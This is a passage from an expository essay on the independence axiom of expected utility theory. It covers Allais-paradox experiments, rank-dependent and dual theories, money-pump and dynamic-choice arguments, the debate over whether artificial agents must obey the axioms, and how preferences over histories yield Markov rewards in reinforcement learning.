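| Huck and Müller, Dutch sample | 28, real | 74.4% | 18.5% | 7.1% |
| Huck and Müller, students | 28, real | 91.9% | 6.8% | 1.4% |
| Blavatskyy | 34, real | 51.4% | 4.3% | 44.3% |

The size of the prize seems to matter more than whether the money is real. In the Dutch sample, the Allais pattern was about as common for a real $28 as for an imaginary $28. Across all the experiments, Blavatskyy and colleagues estimate that the pattern is about ten percentage points more common with imaginary money, but this difference is not statistically significant once they allow for similarities among experiments from the same article. Doubling a real top prize adds about three points. The largest real prize in their data was about $1,700, so the data don't show how people would choose with real millions.

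Conlisk's three-stage version has the same prizes and overall probabilities as his basic one, but it presents the gambles in steps, and the Allais pattern largely disappears. Most people ignore the shared part when it is visible as a separate stage. Some people must therefore respond differently to two descriptions of the same lottery, which violates reduction of compound lotteries.

The last row is hard to reconcile with the pattern Allais found, as well as with expected utility. In his original problem, moving from A to B shifts 11 percentage points of probability away from the middle prize, ten to the top prize and one to winning nothing. Blavatskyy divided the shifted probability equally between those two outcomes, and the violations went in the opposite direction, so a theory in which indifference lines always fan out also fails here.

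Random error makes the evidence harder to interpret. The dispute is mostly about the common ratio effect, a second kind of Allais problem. Kahneman and Tversky (1979) found that 80% of subjects preferred a certain 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000, while 65% preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. The second pair is the first with every chance of winning divided by four, so independence requires the same choice in both. But dividing the chances by four also divides the difference in expected utility by four, so a person who satisfies the axiom but sometimes errs may err more often in the second pair. McGranaghan and colleagues (2024) made this argument, asked subjects for valuations instead of choices, and found no systematic common ratio effect.

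Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, reply that valuations can also mislead when choices are noisy. They prefer to count a violation only when the majority switches sides. By this test, 41% of 143 experimental designs show the common ratio effect and 7% show the reverse. In McGranaghan and colleagues' own experiments, both figures are 10%.

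Noise alone can still make a majority switch from the safe option to the risky one. Suppose two-thirds of a group prefer the safe option in both pairs, but choose it every time in the first pair and only half the time in the second, while everyone else always takes the risky option. Support for the safe option then falls from two-thirds to one-third, though nobody's underlying preference violates independence. Echenique and Tserenjigmid accept that this is possible, but show that a test which allows for it almost never detects real violations. In 10,000 simulated samples from a chooser who violates the axiom, that test detected the violation in 3, and their own test detected it in 9,727.

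The violations may also be small in one sense. *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon* (2025) shows that, for one set of four Allais-type lotteries, changing the mixture probabilities by 0.02 is enough to reconcile the usual choices with an approximate version of independence. But in Allais's own problem, the chance of winning nothing in lottery B is only 0.01, so a change of 0.02 is not negligible.

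### Theories that weaken the axiom

If independence fails, a great deal of economics that assumed it is in doubt. Machina (1982), in *Expected Utility Analysis without the Independence Axiom*, showed how to rescue much of it. He keeps a single function V over lotteries and requires only that it be smooth. A smooth curve looks straight from close up, and in the same way V looks like expected utility for small changes. If a lottery P changes slightly to P*, then

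V(P*) − V(P) ≈ Σ (P*(x) − P(x))·u(x; P).

The local utility u(x; P) is the rate at which V rises with the probability of x, starting from P. Expected utility is the case where u is the same at every P.

A made-up V shows how this accounts for the Allais choices. Nothing, $1 million and $5 million have scores of 0, 1 and 1.15, and V is the average score plus q²/2, where q is the total chance of winning anything. V is 1.5 for A and about 1.495 for B, but about 0.116 for C and 0.12 for D, so this chooser picks A over B and D over C. The local utility of a winning prize is its score plus q. At A, where q is 1, the three local utilities are 0, 2 and 2.15, and the indifference line has a slope of about 13. At C, where q is 0.11, they are 0, 1.11 and 1.26, and the slope is about 7. Allais's slope of 10 lies between the two.

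Many familiar results still hold. A chooser is averse to risk everywhere if and only if the local utility is concave at every lottery, and always prefers shifts of probability towards better outcomes if and only if the local utility is increasing at every lottery. But Bardsley (1993) points out in *Local utility functions* that the local utility function changes when the risk changes a lot. A function measured at one lottery is therefore no longer enough to predict choices everywhere. Smoothness alone also predicts very little, since the indifference curves of a smooth V can fan out, fan in or do both.

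John Quiggin's rank-dependent utility (1982) is a more specific theory that keeps a fixed utility function and distorts the probabilities. Earlier models did this by replacing each probability p with a weight w(p), which leads to absurd choices. Suppose w(0.5) = 0.4 and w(1) = 1, and utility equals money. An even chance of $100 or $101 is then worth 0.4 × 100 + 0.4 × 101 = 80.4, less than a certain $100, even though the gamble never pays less than $100. According to the encyclopedia article *Non-Expected Utility Theory*, this was a known fault of Kahneman and Tversky's original prospect theory.

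Quiggin avoids it by distorting the chance of doing at least as well as each outcome. For three outcomes, from worst to best,

V = u(x₁) + w(p₂ + p₃)·[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + w(p₃)·[u(x₃) − u(x₂)],

where w increases from w(0) = 0 to w(1) = 1. The even chance of $100 or $101 is now worth 100 + 0.4 × 1 = $100.40. With w(p) = p, the formula is ordinary expected utility.

Setting u(0) = 0, we can see exactly when this theory produces A and D:

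1 − w(0.99) > w(0.10)·[u(5) − u(1)]/u(1) > w(0.11) − w(0.10).

In the Allais paradox, many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Suppose a function w weights the probability of getting at least a given amount, and u(0) = 0. These preferences then require 1 − w(0.99) > w(0.10)[u($5M) − u($1M)]/u($1M) > w(0.11) − w(0.10), so the last percentage point before certainty must carry more weight than the step from 10% to 11%. Under expected utility, w(p) = p and both outer terms are 0.01, so no utility function satisfies the inequality. With w(p) = p², the outer terms are about 0.020 and 0.002, and a square-root utility satisfies the inequality with a middle term of about 0.012.

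Rank-dependent utility keeps completeness, transitivity, continuity and the preference for better outcomes. It restricts independence to gambles whose outcomes put the possible events in the same order from worst to best, such as bets that all pay more on heads than on tails.

Menahem Yaari (1987), in *The Dual Theory of Choice under Risk*, moved the axiom from probabilities to payments. A half-and-half probability mixture of a certain 10 with an even gamble between 4 and 16 gives 10 half the time, and 4 or 16 a quarter of the time each. A half-and-half payment mixture averages the amounts, worst with worst and best with best, which gives an even gamble between 7 and 13. Yaari requires preferences to survive payment mixtures. For payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, EconPort's *The Dual Theory* gives the resulting formula as

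V = ∫ f(G(t)) dt, for t from 0 to 1,

where G(t) is the probability of receiving more than t, and f is continuous and never decreases. With f(p) = p, this is the mean.

*Dual Betweenness* notes that Yaari's theory is the special case of rank-dependent utility in which utility is linear in money. All of the chooser's caution then comes from f. With f(p) = p³ and payoffs in millions, A is worth 1 and B about 0.974, while C is worth about 0.001 and D 0.005. The chooser therefore picks A and D again. CVaR, the average return in the worst fraction of cases, belongs to this family.

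Because Yaari's theory is linear in money, multiplying every payoff by a million, or adding the same amount to each, never changes the preferences of someone who follows it. This is convenient for a designer who wants the scale of rewards not to matter, but it means the theory cannot explain why someone would gamble with $10 and refuse the same gamble with $10 million. EconPort describes the theory's anomalies as the exact reverse of those of expected utility.

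### Redescribing the outcomes

A defender of independence can also keep the axiom and argue that the table of tickets omits part of the outcome. Someone who gets nothing from B regrets giving up a certain $1 million, while someone who gets nothing from D has just had ordinary bad luck. If these are different outcomes, they can have different utilities. Let $5 million have a utility of 1, $1 million 0.9, nothing without regret 0, and nothing with regret −0.2. Then A has an expected utility of 0.9 and B 0.899, while C has 0.099 and D 0.1, so choosing A over B and D over C maximises expected utility.

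Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) generalize this in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*. They define an outcome to include which option the person chose and what every option would have paid. Preferences over lotteries of these outcomes can satisfy all four axioms. They apply this to Kahneman and Tversky's choices between $3,000 and $4,000, using a utility equal to the payoff plus 1 − exp(−λr), where r is how much better the chosen option did than the other one. They report that any λ of at least 0.003 reproduces the usual choices. Regret can therefore represent these choices, but this function is hard to believe as a description of anyone's regret, because even at 0.003, missing out on $4,000 subtracts about 163,000 from utility, while each dollar received adds 1.

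The objection is that redescribing outcomes can make the axiom consistent with any evidence. If the description of every outcome includes which options were available, no choice between one pair of gambles can conflict with a choice between another pair. In Koch and colleagues' version, the two options in a pair no longer have a common part, because every outcome includes the choice that led to it. The axiom still holds, but it no longer rules out choosing A and D. To get back to ordinary utility, they have to add a fifth axiom, under which the payoffs of unchosen options don't matter. Independence therefore restricts choices only once we decide which differences between outcomes count.

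Regret theory, which several economists developed around 1982, keeps the outcomes as sums of money and gives up transitivity instead. It compares two independent gambles by averaging r(x, y), the satisfaction of receiving x when the other gamble would have paid y. If r(x, y) = u(x) − u(y), the theory reduces to expected utility. Otherwise, preferences can be cyclic. *Reconsiderations in the foundations of decision under uncertainty* (1987) suggests that the dispute between Allais and Savage is better understood as being about transitivity and whether only the overall probabilities of outcomes should matter.

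In reinforcement learning, whether choosing A and D violates independence depends on how the designer defines an outcome. If the outcome is the return, getting nothing is the same outcome whichever options were offered, so choosing A and D violates independence. If the outcome is the whole history and the agent observes the options before it chooses, getting nothing is a different outcome when the options differ, and a utility function can assign the two outcomes different values. The reward must then depend on what the agent could have chosen as well as on what it received.

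## Why should an agent obey the independence axiom?

Someone who takes the sure $1 million in one Allais choice and the small chance of $5 million in the other doesn't obviously lose anything by it, because each choice happens once and neither affects the other. But when choices follow one another, a person who violates independence can make a plan and find, halfway through, that she no longer wants to carry it out. The main arguments for the axiom build on this possibility.

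### Three principles and a tree

Suppose a random draw determines whether the agent gets a choice. With probability p, it chooses between lotteries A and B. With probability 1−p, it gets lottery C instead. Before the draw, the agent can plan to take either A or B if the choice comes up.

Three principles connect these plans to the independence axiom:

- Reduction of compound lotteries: only overall probabilities matter, so the plan to take A is simply the mixture pA + (1−p)C, and the plan to take B is pB + (1−p)C.
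- Dynamic consistency: the agent carries out at each later point the plan that it judged best at the start. At the choice point, it therefore ranks A and B as it ranked the two plans.
- Consequentialism: a choice depends only on what is still possible at that point. Once C is out of the picture, the agent ranks A and B as if C had never been a possibility. (In ethics the word means something else.)

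By reduction, pA + (1−p)C is at least as good as pB + (1−p)C exactly when the plan to take A is at least as good as the plan to take B. By dynamic consistency, that holds exactly when the agent, at the choice point, finds A at least as good as B. By consequentialism, that holds exactly when A is at least as good as B in an ordinary one-off choice. Together, these steps imply the independence axiom, so any agent that violates the axiom must violate at least one of the three principles.

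*On The Independence Axiom* traces the argument for independence to a 1988 paper by the economist Peter Hammond and lists only dynamic consistency and consequentialism as assumptions. The argument also needs reduction, because without it the agent could rank a plan differently from the mixture that the plan produces.

The Allais choices show how an agent's plans can conflict with its later choices. Suppose an agent receives C with probability 0.89 and otherwise chooses between a sure $1 million and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. A typical Allais chooser plans to take the sure million if C is $1 million, but to gamble if C is nothing. Once she learns that she won't receive C, she faces the same two options in both cases. If she then chooses the same way both times, she breaks one of her plans.

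People who changed their answers when Conlisk presented the gambles in stages violated reduction. An agent that abandons its best plan, or never adopts it because it expects to abandon it, violates dynamic consistency. An agent that sticks to the plan because of what might have happened violates consequentialism. Some risk-sensitive learning algorithms also violate one of these three conditions.

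### The money pump

A money pump is a series of offers that gets an agent to pay for something it could have kept for free. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) describes a person who prefers a sure $1 million to an even chance of $3 million, but prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. This is the common ratio effect again, because mixing a one-in-three chance of nothing into both options of the first pair produces the second pair.

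An agent with these preferences can lose money if it does not look ahead. Suppose it holds a ticket with a two-in-three chance of winning $1 million. Before the draw, a trader offers to change the prize to an even chance of $3 million, for a fee of $100. That would give the agent a one-in-three chance of $3 million overall, which it prefers, so it pays. If the ticket wins, the trader offers to change the prize back to a sure $1 million for another $100, and the agent pays again. It now has the $1 million that its original ticket would have won, minus $200. If the ticket loses, the agent wins nothing and has still paid $100.

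An agent that looks ahead avoids this trap. It refuses the first trade because it knows that it would switch back after a win, so the trade would only cost it money. Gustafsson therefore gives another version, in which the agent pays because it looks ahead.

This time the agent starts with the ticket it prefers, which has a two-in-three chance of winning a gamble with an even chance of $3 million. The trader offers to go away for $100. If the agent refuses and the ticket wins, he will come back and offer a sure $1 million in exchange for the gamble, at no charge. The agent reasons backwards. It would accept the million after a win, so refusing to pay now would give it a two-in-three chance of $1 million. It prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million, even after paying $100, so it pays the trader to prevent the later swap. However the draws turn out, it ends up $100 poorer than if it had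 refused both offers and kept its ticket.

The argument has six assumptions:

- Strict preferences have some margin. If the agent prefers one ticket to another, it still does after paying some small fee.
- The agent works backwards from later choices, at least at points it can reach without choosing irrationally.
- What it is rational to do at a point does not depend on parts of the tree that the agent cannot reach from there.
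- A rational agent that knows the whole set-up does not pay for what it could keep for free.
- The set-up is possible.
- Preferences that would force an agent to act irrationally in some possible situation are themselves irrational.

Because of the last assumption, it doesn't matter that few such traders exist. The assumption about unreachable parts of the tree is consequentialism again, and most of the replies reject it.

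### Dominance without a trader

Gustafsson (2020), in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, gives a simpler argument that needs neither a trader nor a fee. It returns to the tree in which chance leads either to C or to a choice between A and B. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, but prefers the mixture of B and C to the mixture of A and C. At the start it prefers the plan to take B, but at the choice point it prefers the plan to take A, so whichever plan it follows, at one of these points it could follow one it prefers. Gustafsson assumes only that a rational agent never follows a plan at any point it can reach when it could follow one it prefers there, and that rational preferences never force irrational conduct. The argument still relies on consequentialism, because the agent compares plans at the choice point using its ordinary preference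 between A and B.

This argument only rules out strict reversals. An agent can also violate independence by preferring A to B while being indifferent between the two mixtures. To show that this gap matters, Gustafsson constructs a theory that he admits is implausible. Outcomes are good, neutral or "cancelling", and a lottery's value is its chance of a good outcome minus its chance of a cancelling one, or zero if that is negative. A good outcome is better than a neutral one, but if we mix each half-and-half with a cancelling outcome, both mixtures are worth zero. This ranking is complete, transitive and continuous, and it never reverses a strict preference, yet it is not an expected-utility ranking. To get the full axiom, Gustafsson also has to assume completeness, transitivity and preferences with a margin, and that making one possible outcome worse makes the whole lottery worse.

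The simple argument doesn't rule out the Allais choices either. An Allais chooser could be indifferent between a sure million and a 10/11 chance of $5 million, and then there is no reversal. For this case, Gustafsson uses a tree in which a fair coin decides which of the two Allais choices the agent faces, and the option it prefers always costs a little extra, say $100. On heads, it pays to get the sure million. On tails, it pays to get the 10% chance of $5 million. Seen from the start, its two plans look like this:

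| Plan | $5 million | $1 million | Nothing | Fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for the preferred option each time | 5% | 50% | 45% | $100 |
| Refuse to pay each time | 5% | 50% | 45% | none |

The agent pays $100 without changing its chances. A preference for safety can't explain this, because paying doesn't reduce the risk. Gustafsson points out that the philosopher Lara Buchak, who defends the Allais choices, accepts a stronger dominance principle than this argument needs.

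### Sticking to the plan

In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), the philosopher Edward McClennen answers the money pump with resolute choice. A resolute agent compares whole plans at the start, adopts the best one and carries it out, even at points where it would otherwise have chosen differently. It refuses to pay the trader to go away, and if its ticket wins, it turns down the million. So it keeps its one-in-three chance of $3 million and pays nothing.

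*On The Independence Axiom* relies on this reply. It argues that an agent avoids exploitation by following through on its plans, and that obeying independence is only one way to do so. The post originally claimed that looking ahead was also enough to avoid exploitation. The author added a correction after the philosopher Elliott Thornley pointed out that agents who look ahead can still end up paying for what they could have kept.

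It is hard to explain why an agent that has won the first draw would turn down the million, since it prefers a sure million to an even chance of $3 million. Gustafsson examines six accounts of how a plan could make the agent refuse, and rejects them all.

On one account, the agent carries out the plan against its preference. Gustafsson considers this irrational, because the preference should already reflect everything the agent cares about. After the win, the agent can either carry out the plan or take the million. A defender can say that carrying out the plan is better than never having made it, but never having made it is no longer an option.

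On another account, adopting the plan changes the agent's preferences. The agent then avoids the pump by giving up the preferences that made it vulnerable, which Gustafsson counts as a success for the money-pump argument. Or the plan might remove the agent's ability to accept the offer, as the ropes stopped Odysseus from going to the Sirens. But binding oneself is an extra option that the original decision tree doesn't contain, and its drawbacks could make it unattractive.

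The agent might also care about keeping to its plans, or about not being exploited. Some writers treat this as a preference about preferences, and others include it in the outcomes. Gustafsson thinks it belongs in the outcomes if anywhere, but he sees no reason to care about it. After the win, the agent's reasons for making the plan no longer apply, and the chance to get something for free is a sunk cost. On the remaining account, the agent follows its plan unless it prefers not to. This may help agents with incomplete preferences, but here the agent prefers the million.

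These objections work well against a person who wants the million and forces herself to refuse it, but they are weaker against an agent that never ranks the remaining options separately. The post replies that an agent can have preferences about whole courses of events, and that these preferences favour the same action at every point, so the agent never acts against them or revises them. Gustafsson would ask why the agent should still care about possibilities that are gone, so the dispute comes back to consequentialism. In a machine, at least, resolute choice needs no willpower, because a designer can compute the best plan once, store it as a policy and let the program run it.

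### Risks already borne

In 1989 Machina gave another reason to reject consequentialism: a risk someone has already borne can affect what she should do next. In his example, which Gustafsson discusses, a mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She is indifferent between giving it to Abigail and giving it to Benjamin, but she would rather toss a coin than do either. Her preference for the coin toss violates independence, and even the weaker axiom of betweenness.

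The coin comes up for Abigail. If only the remaining possibilities mattered, the mother should want to toss again, since a toss is still better than giving Abigail the treat outright. Instead she gives it to Abigail, which seems reasonable.

Gustafsson agrees that the mother is rational but denies that she violates the axiom. She cares whether Abigail gets the treat through a fair toss or through favouritism, so these are different outcomes. The same kind of redescription can make the Allais choices of someone who fears regret consistent with the axiom. Gustafsson allows such a redescription only if it is rational to care about the difference. He thinks it is rational to care about fairness to a child, but not about whether one could earlier have kept a ticket for free. Much of this disagreement is therefore about values.

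Buchak rejects the axiom more directly. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013) she defends rank-dependent utility, which she calls risk-weighted expected utility, as a theory of how people should choose. According to a commenter on *On The Independence Axiom*, she compares a gamble, which distributes benefits among possible future selves, to a policy that distributes benefits among people. It is reasonable to prefer a society with more equality, so it may also be reasonable to prefer a gamble with more equal results. One difference is that all the people in a society exist, while only one of the possible selves ever will.

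Risk-weighted preferences can be vulnerable to the trader who offers to go away. Suppose utility equals money and the weighting function is w(p) = p/(3−2p). The four options in the money pump then have these values:

| Option | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million for certain | 1 | $1,000,000 |
| 1/2 chance of $3 million | 1/4 | $750,000 |
| 1/3 chance of $3 million | 1/7 | about $428,600 |
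| 2/3 chance of $1 million | 2/5 | $400,000 |

The trader exploits these preferences. If the agent looks ahead but cannot commit to a plan, it will pay him up to about $28,600 to leave. It can avoid this by being resolute, meaning sticking to its plan, or it can accept the loss as a consequence of its attitude to risk.

### Do artificial agents have to obey?

Writers on AI safety have often cited "coherence theorems", which supposedly prove that an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will follow a dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse than some available alternative in a way the agent cares about. Thornley objects that there are no such theorems. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is not about dominated strategies. Money-pump arguments are, but their conclusions are not theorems, because they depend on substantive assumptions that may be false. He also distinguishes the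 claim that rationality requires the axioms from the claim that advanced AI systems will satisfy them, which someone could doubt while accepting the first.

Thornley adds that Gustafsson's other arguments depend on completeness, which artificial agents may not satisfy. The argument for the full independence axiom does need completeness, but the simpler argument against strict reversals, which proves less, does not.

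*Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* proves a theorem that starts from an agent's behaviour instead of its preferences. The first premise, consequentialism, is that the agent's behaviour depends only on the ordered list of lotteries it can choose from. The second premise, reflective stability, concerns an agent that appoints a successor to face one decision, picked at random from several with probabilities that don't depend on who is appointed. If some candidate would bring about the same results as the agent would in every decision, the agent's choice of successor must lead to the results that this candidate would produce.

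The agent from the money pump fails this test. Suppose its successor has a two-in-three chance of getting to choose between a sure $1 million and a 50% chance of $3 million, and otherwise gets nothing. One candidate would take the sure $1 million, as the agent itself would, and another would gamble. Appointing the first gives a two-in-three chance of $1 million, and appointing the second gives a one-in-three chance of $3 million. The agent prefers the one-in-three chance of $3 million, so it appoints the gambler.

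The proof represents each lottery as a point, as in the probability triangle, but with one coordinate for every outcome. For each decision, we draw arrows from the lottery the agent brings about to the others it could have brought about. No two arrows can point in opposite directions, even if they come from different decisions. If they did, we could construct two appointments that offer the agent the same list of lotteries but in which stability requires different choices. Behaviour that depends only on the list cannot meet both requirements.

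A similar construction shows that the directions of the arrows form a convex set. If we move all the arrows to a common starting point, some flat surface through that point must therefore have no arrows on one side. The direction perpendicular to this surface, pointing to the empty side, has one coordinate for each outcome, and these coordinates are the utilities. No available lottery lies further in that direction than the agent's own, so the agent maximises expected utility.

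Some arrows may lie in the surface, which means two lotteries have equal expected utility. Repeating the argument inside the surface gives a second set of utilities to break the tie, then a third, and so on. The theorem's "expected utility maximisers" therefore have a series of utility functions in order of priority, which von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom would rule out.

The theorem does not assume independence, but its premises are close to the three principles that imply it. Appointing a successor is like choosing a plan, and reflective stability is like dynamic consistency. The agent also sees only the overall probabilities each candidate would produce, which is reduction. A resolute agent whose choices depend on an earlier plan violates the first premise, so the theorem doesn't apply. The post acknowledges that agents rarely appoint successors and suggests that choosing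 a thought may be similar, since the thought influences what the agent does next.

### Growth rates

An agent that rejects independence may have a practical reason to act as if it accepted it. *On The Independence Axiom* discusses a 2009 argument by Stuart Armstrong about agents that face many independent lotteries whose results add up. A hundred lotteries, each with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 5, have a total with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 50. With 10,000 lotteries, the mean is 10,000 and the standard deviation only 500. Because the spread shrinks relative to the mean as lotteries are added, an agent that cares about the total and isn't risk-loving should focus mostly on the mean.

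According to the post, however, this doesn't work when results multiply. For example, if a fair coin toss increases your wealth by 50% on heads and reduces it by 40% on tails, mean wealth grows by 5% per toss. But one head and one tail together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so almost everyone who keeps playing ends up with almost nothing. The physicist Ole Peters and his collaborators developed ergodicity economics, in which an agent should maximise the growth rate of wealth along a single history instead of the mean across many.

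According to the post, an agent that follows this advice is naturally resolute and rationally violates independence. It scores wealth by its logarithm when bets multiply wealth and by wealth itself when bets add to it, so its preference between two gambles can depend on what they are mixed with.

Commenters objected that maximising long-run growth amounts to maximising expected log wealth. An agent with logarithmic utility also refuses the coin toss, and it satisfies independence. Its best policy depends on the environment, but its preferences about final wealth stay the same. The author replied that a growth-maximising agent and a log-utility agent differ when gains and losses are added to wealth rather than multiplying it, because ergodicity economics then recommends complete risk neutrality. One commenter answered that a log-utility agent is also nearly risk-neutral when bets are small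 compared with its wealth, and that risk neutrality about large bets can lead to ruin.

The commenters seem to have the better argument. The theory doesn't violate the independence axiom for bets that multiply wealth, which are its best case. It may violate the axiom for other bets, but only because its scoring rule changes. Another commenter noted that the theory then has no single rule for comparing a bet that multiplies wealth with one that adds to it.

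### Choosing whole policies

Scott Garrabrant, who works on the mathematical foundations of agency, has a more general objection. In a 2022 comment that the post quotes, he says every argument for utility he knows of assumes that agents stop caring about possible worlds once they observe they are not in them. In his alternative, geometric rationality, an agent calculates a lottery's expected utility from several points of view and takes the geometric mean of the results.

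His example is a married couple, Alice and Bob, who are deciding where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. There is also an 80% chance that Bob will get a job in California, which he would like much more than either city. Suppose Alice's utilities for Atlanta, Boston and California are 3, 2 and 2, and Bob's are 1, 2 and 10. With two equally weighted people, ranking by the geometric mean is the same as ranking by the product:

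| Option | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Boston | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 80% California, otherwise Atlanta | 2.2 | 8.2 | 18.04 |
| 80% California, otherwise Boston | 2 | 8.4 | 16.8 |

If California is not a possibility, they choose Boston. If it is, they plan to move to Atlanta should the California job fall through, because Bob will already have had a good chance of getting what he wanted. These choices violate independence. When the job does fall through, a trader might expect them to pay a penny to switch to Boston, but they refuse and move to Atlanta as planned.

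The couple could satisfy the axiom by treating Atlanta after a lost job offer as a different outcome from Atlanta when there was never a job. Like the mother, they care about fairness, which is easy to understand between two people. Garrabrant thinks one person can reasonably treat her own competing desires the same way, a claim that is harder to accept.

*Is "VNM-agent" one of several options* applies another of Garrabrant's ideas to economies. People who care a lot about a possible event spend money preparing for it, so they have less influence if it doesn't happen. Adding a chance of the event therefore changes what the economy pursues when the event doesn't happen, which violates independence. Yet economies become more capable over time. The post offers economies only as a possible example of a stable optimiser that is not an expected-utility maximiser.

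Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, also questioned the axiom in *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* (2009). Dai accepted it for uncertainty about the state of the world but doubted it for uncertainty about one's own place in the world. If a lottery gives either A or C, only one of them happens. But if there are two copies of an agent and neither knows which one it is, both copies' outcomes happen, and the value of one may depend on the other.

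Updateless decision theory came partly out of this question. An updateless agent chooses one policy for all the observations it might make and keeps to it after learning which one it has made. It gives up consequentialism, so it can violate independence without falling for the money pump. But as one commenter on *On The Independence Axiom* pointed out, an updateless agent can still satisfy the axiom when it ranks whole policies, even if its later choices seem to violate it when viewed separately.

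Benja Fallenstein argued in 2012 that an agent choosing among complete plans should satisfy the independence axiom. If one result of an experiment would make an action look better than an alternative, and the other result would make it look no worse, the action should already look better before the experiment. *On The Independence Axiom* accepts this for an agent that surveys all possible histories from outside time, but not for one that has to act as events unfold. Wei Dai's account of updateless choice used expected utility for uncertainty about mathematical facts, as a placeholder for a problem that Dai believes is still open.

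## When can preferences over histories be written as a sum of rewards?

An agent that satisfies the four axioms has a utility for every complete history, but reinforcement learning requires a reward for every step. Converting the utilities into rewards is easy, although each reward then depends on everything that happened before it.

### Rewards that depend on the whole history

Let a transition t be one observation and the action that follows it, and write h·t for the history h with t added at the end. Bowling and colleagues define the reward for t as the change in utility when t is added:

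r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h).

If the empty history has utility 0, these rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, because the intermediate utilities cancel. In this sense, the four axioms alone are enough for the reward hypothesis.

The reward depends on the history h, which is a problem for whoever has to calculate it. If the operator values only the first can from each room, the calculation requires remembering which rooms the earlier cans came from. In general, it requires a complete memory of the past, which perhaps no bounded agent or observer has.

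The number of histories also grows very quickly with their length. The textbook robot has five combinations of battery level and action, so a reward that depends only on the latest combination takes five numbers, but there are about 95 trillion sequences of 20 combinations. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives this growth as one reason to focus on Markov rewards, since it is unclear whether an agent could learn from a reward that depends on the whole history.

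### Temporal γ-indifference

Bowling and colleagues get Markov rewards by adding a fifth axiom, which is about strength of preference. Suppose we want to express that A is better than B by α times as much as C is better than D. In utilities, this is

u(A) − u(B) = α(u(C) − u(D)).

Moving the negative terms to the other side and dividing by 1 + α gives

1/(1+α)·u(A) + α/(1+α)·u(D) = 1/(1+α)·u(B) + α/(1+α)·u(C).

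The weights on each side add up to 1, so each side is the expected utility of a mixture. A claim about strength of preference is therefore equivalent to indifference between two mixtures. If α is 1, for example, the agent is indifferent between a fair coin toss for A or D and a fair coin toss for B or C. This equivalence relies on independence, without which indifference between the mixtures might have no bearing on how strongly the agent prefers A to B.

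Now let t·A be the lottery A with the transition t placed in front of every history. The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, requires each transition t to have a number γ(t) from 0 to 1 such that, for all lotteries A and B,

1/(1+γ(t))·(t·A) + γ(t)/(1+γ(t))·B ~ 1/(1+γ(t))·(t·B) + γ(t)/(1+γ(t))·A.

This means that placing t before any two futures A and B shrinks the difference in value between them to γ(t) times its original size. The factor γ(t) can depend on t but not on A or B.

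Suppose a coin toss decides whether a robot has a good day or a bad day, and one of the two days would begin with a ten-minute software update. If the discount factor γ is 1 for the update, the operator must be indifferent between having the update before the good day and having it before the bad day.

### The Markov reward theorem

Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences over lotteries of finite histories satisfy all five axioms if and only if expected utility represents them, with a utility function that gives the empty history 0 and satisfies

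u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

for every transition t and history h. The reward r(t) depends only on t.

The proof is short. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem supplies u, and we can add a constant so that the empty history has a utility of 0. Let r(t) be the utility of the history that consists of t alone. In the fifth axiom, let A be the history h and B the empty history. Taking expected utilities and multiplying by 1 + γ(t) gives

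u(t·h) + γ(t)·0 = r(t) + γ(t)u(h),

which is the formula. In the other direction, the formula implies that u(t·h) − γ(t)u(h) is the same for every h. Writing this out for two histories and rearranging gives the axiom.

If we apply the formula repeatedly, a history of three transitions has the utility

r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃).

If γ is the same for every transition, this is the usual discounted return, which becomes a plain sum when γ = 1. A transition with γ = 0 ends the episode, because later rewards don't count. The preferences determine which case applies. Most practical work uses a single discount factor, so *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) restates the axiom with one fixed γ.

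Endless tasks without discounting also fit, because the convention is to compare policies after n steps. If one policy earns 2 per step minus a one-time set-up penalty of 50, and another earns 1.9 per step with no penalty, the first is ahead at every point after step 500. A policy with a higher average reward per step always ranks higher under this convention.

The rewards are unique except for their scale. We can multiply them all by the same positive number without changing the preferences they represent, but we can't add a constant to each, because the utility of the empty history is fixed at 0. Adding 2 to every reward in the maze changed the best policy because the new rewards represented different preferences.

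### Recovering rewards from judgements

We can work out r and γ from an operator's judgements about very short histories. Let c be a transition in which the robot collects a can and d one in which its battery dies. Set the utility of a single can to 1 and that of the empty history, "nothing", to 0. The operator then makes three judgements:

| She is indifferent between | and | which implies |
|---|---|---|
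| One can | A 5/9 chance of two cans, otherwise nothing | u(c·c) = 1.8 |
| Nothing | A 3/4 chance of a can, otherwise a dead battery | u(d) = −3 |
| Nothing | A 5/7 chance of a can, otherwise a dead battery followed by a can | u(d·c) = −2.5 |

The rewards are the utilities of the one-step histories, so r(c) = 1 and r(d) = −3. A can adds 0.8 after another can and 0.5 after a dead battery, so γ(c) = 0.8 and γ(d) = 0.5. The lower discount factor would make sense if a rescue takes a long time.

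These four numbers determine the utility of every sequence of cans and dead batteries. A can followed by a dead battery is worth 1 + 0.8 × (−3) = −1.4, and the reverse order is worth −2.5. The operator prefers a later breakdown, and Markov rewards represent this preference without memory of earlier steps.

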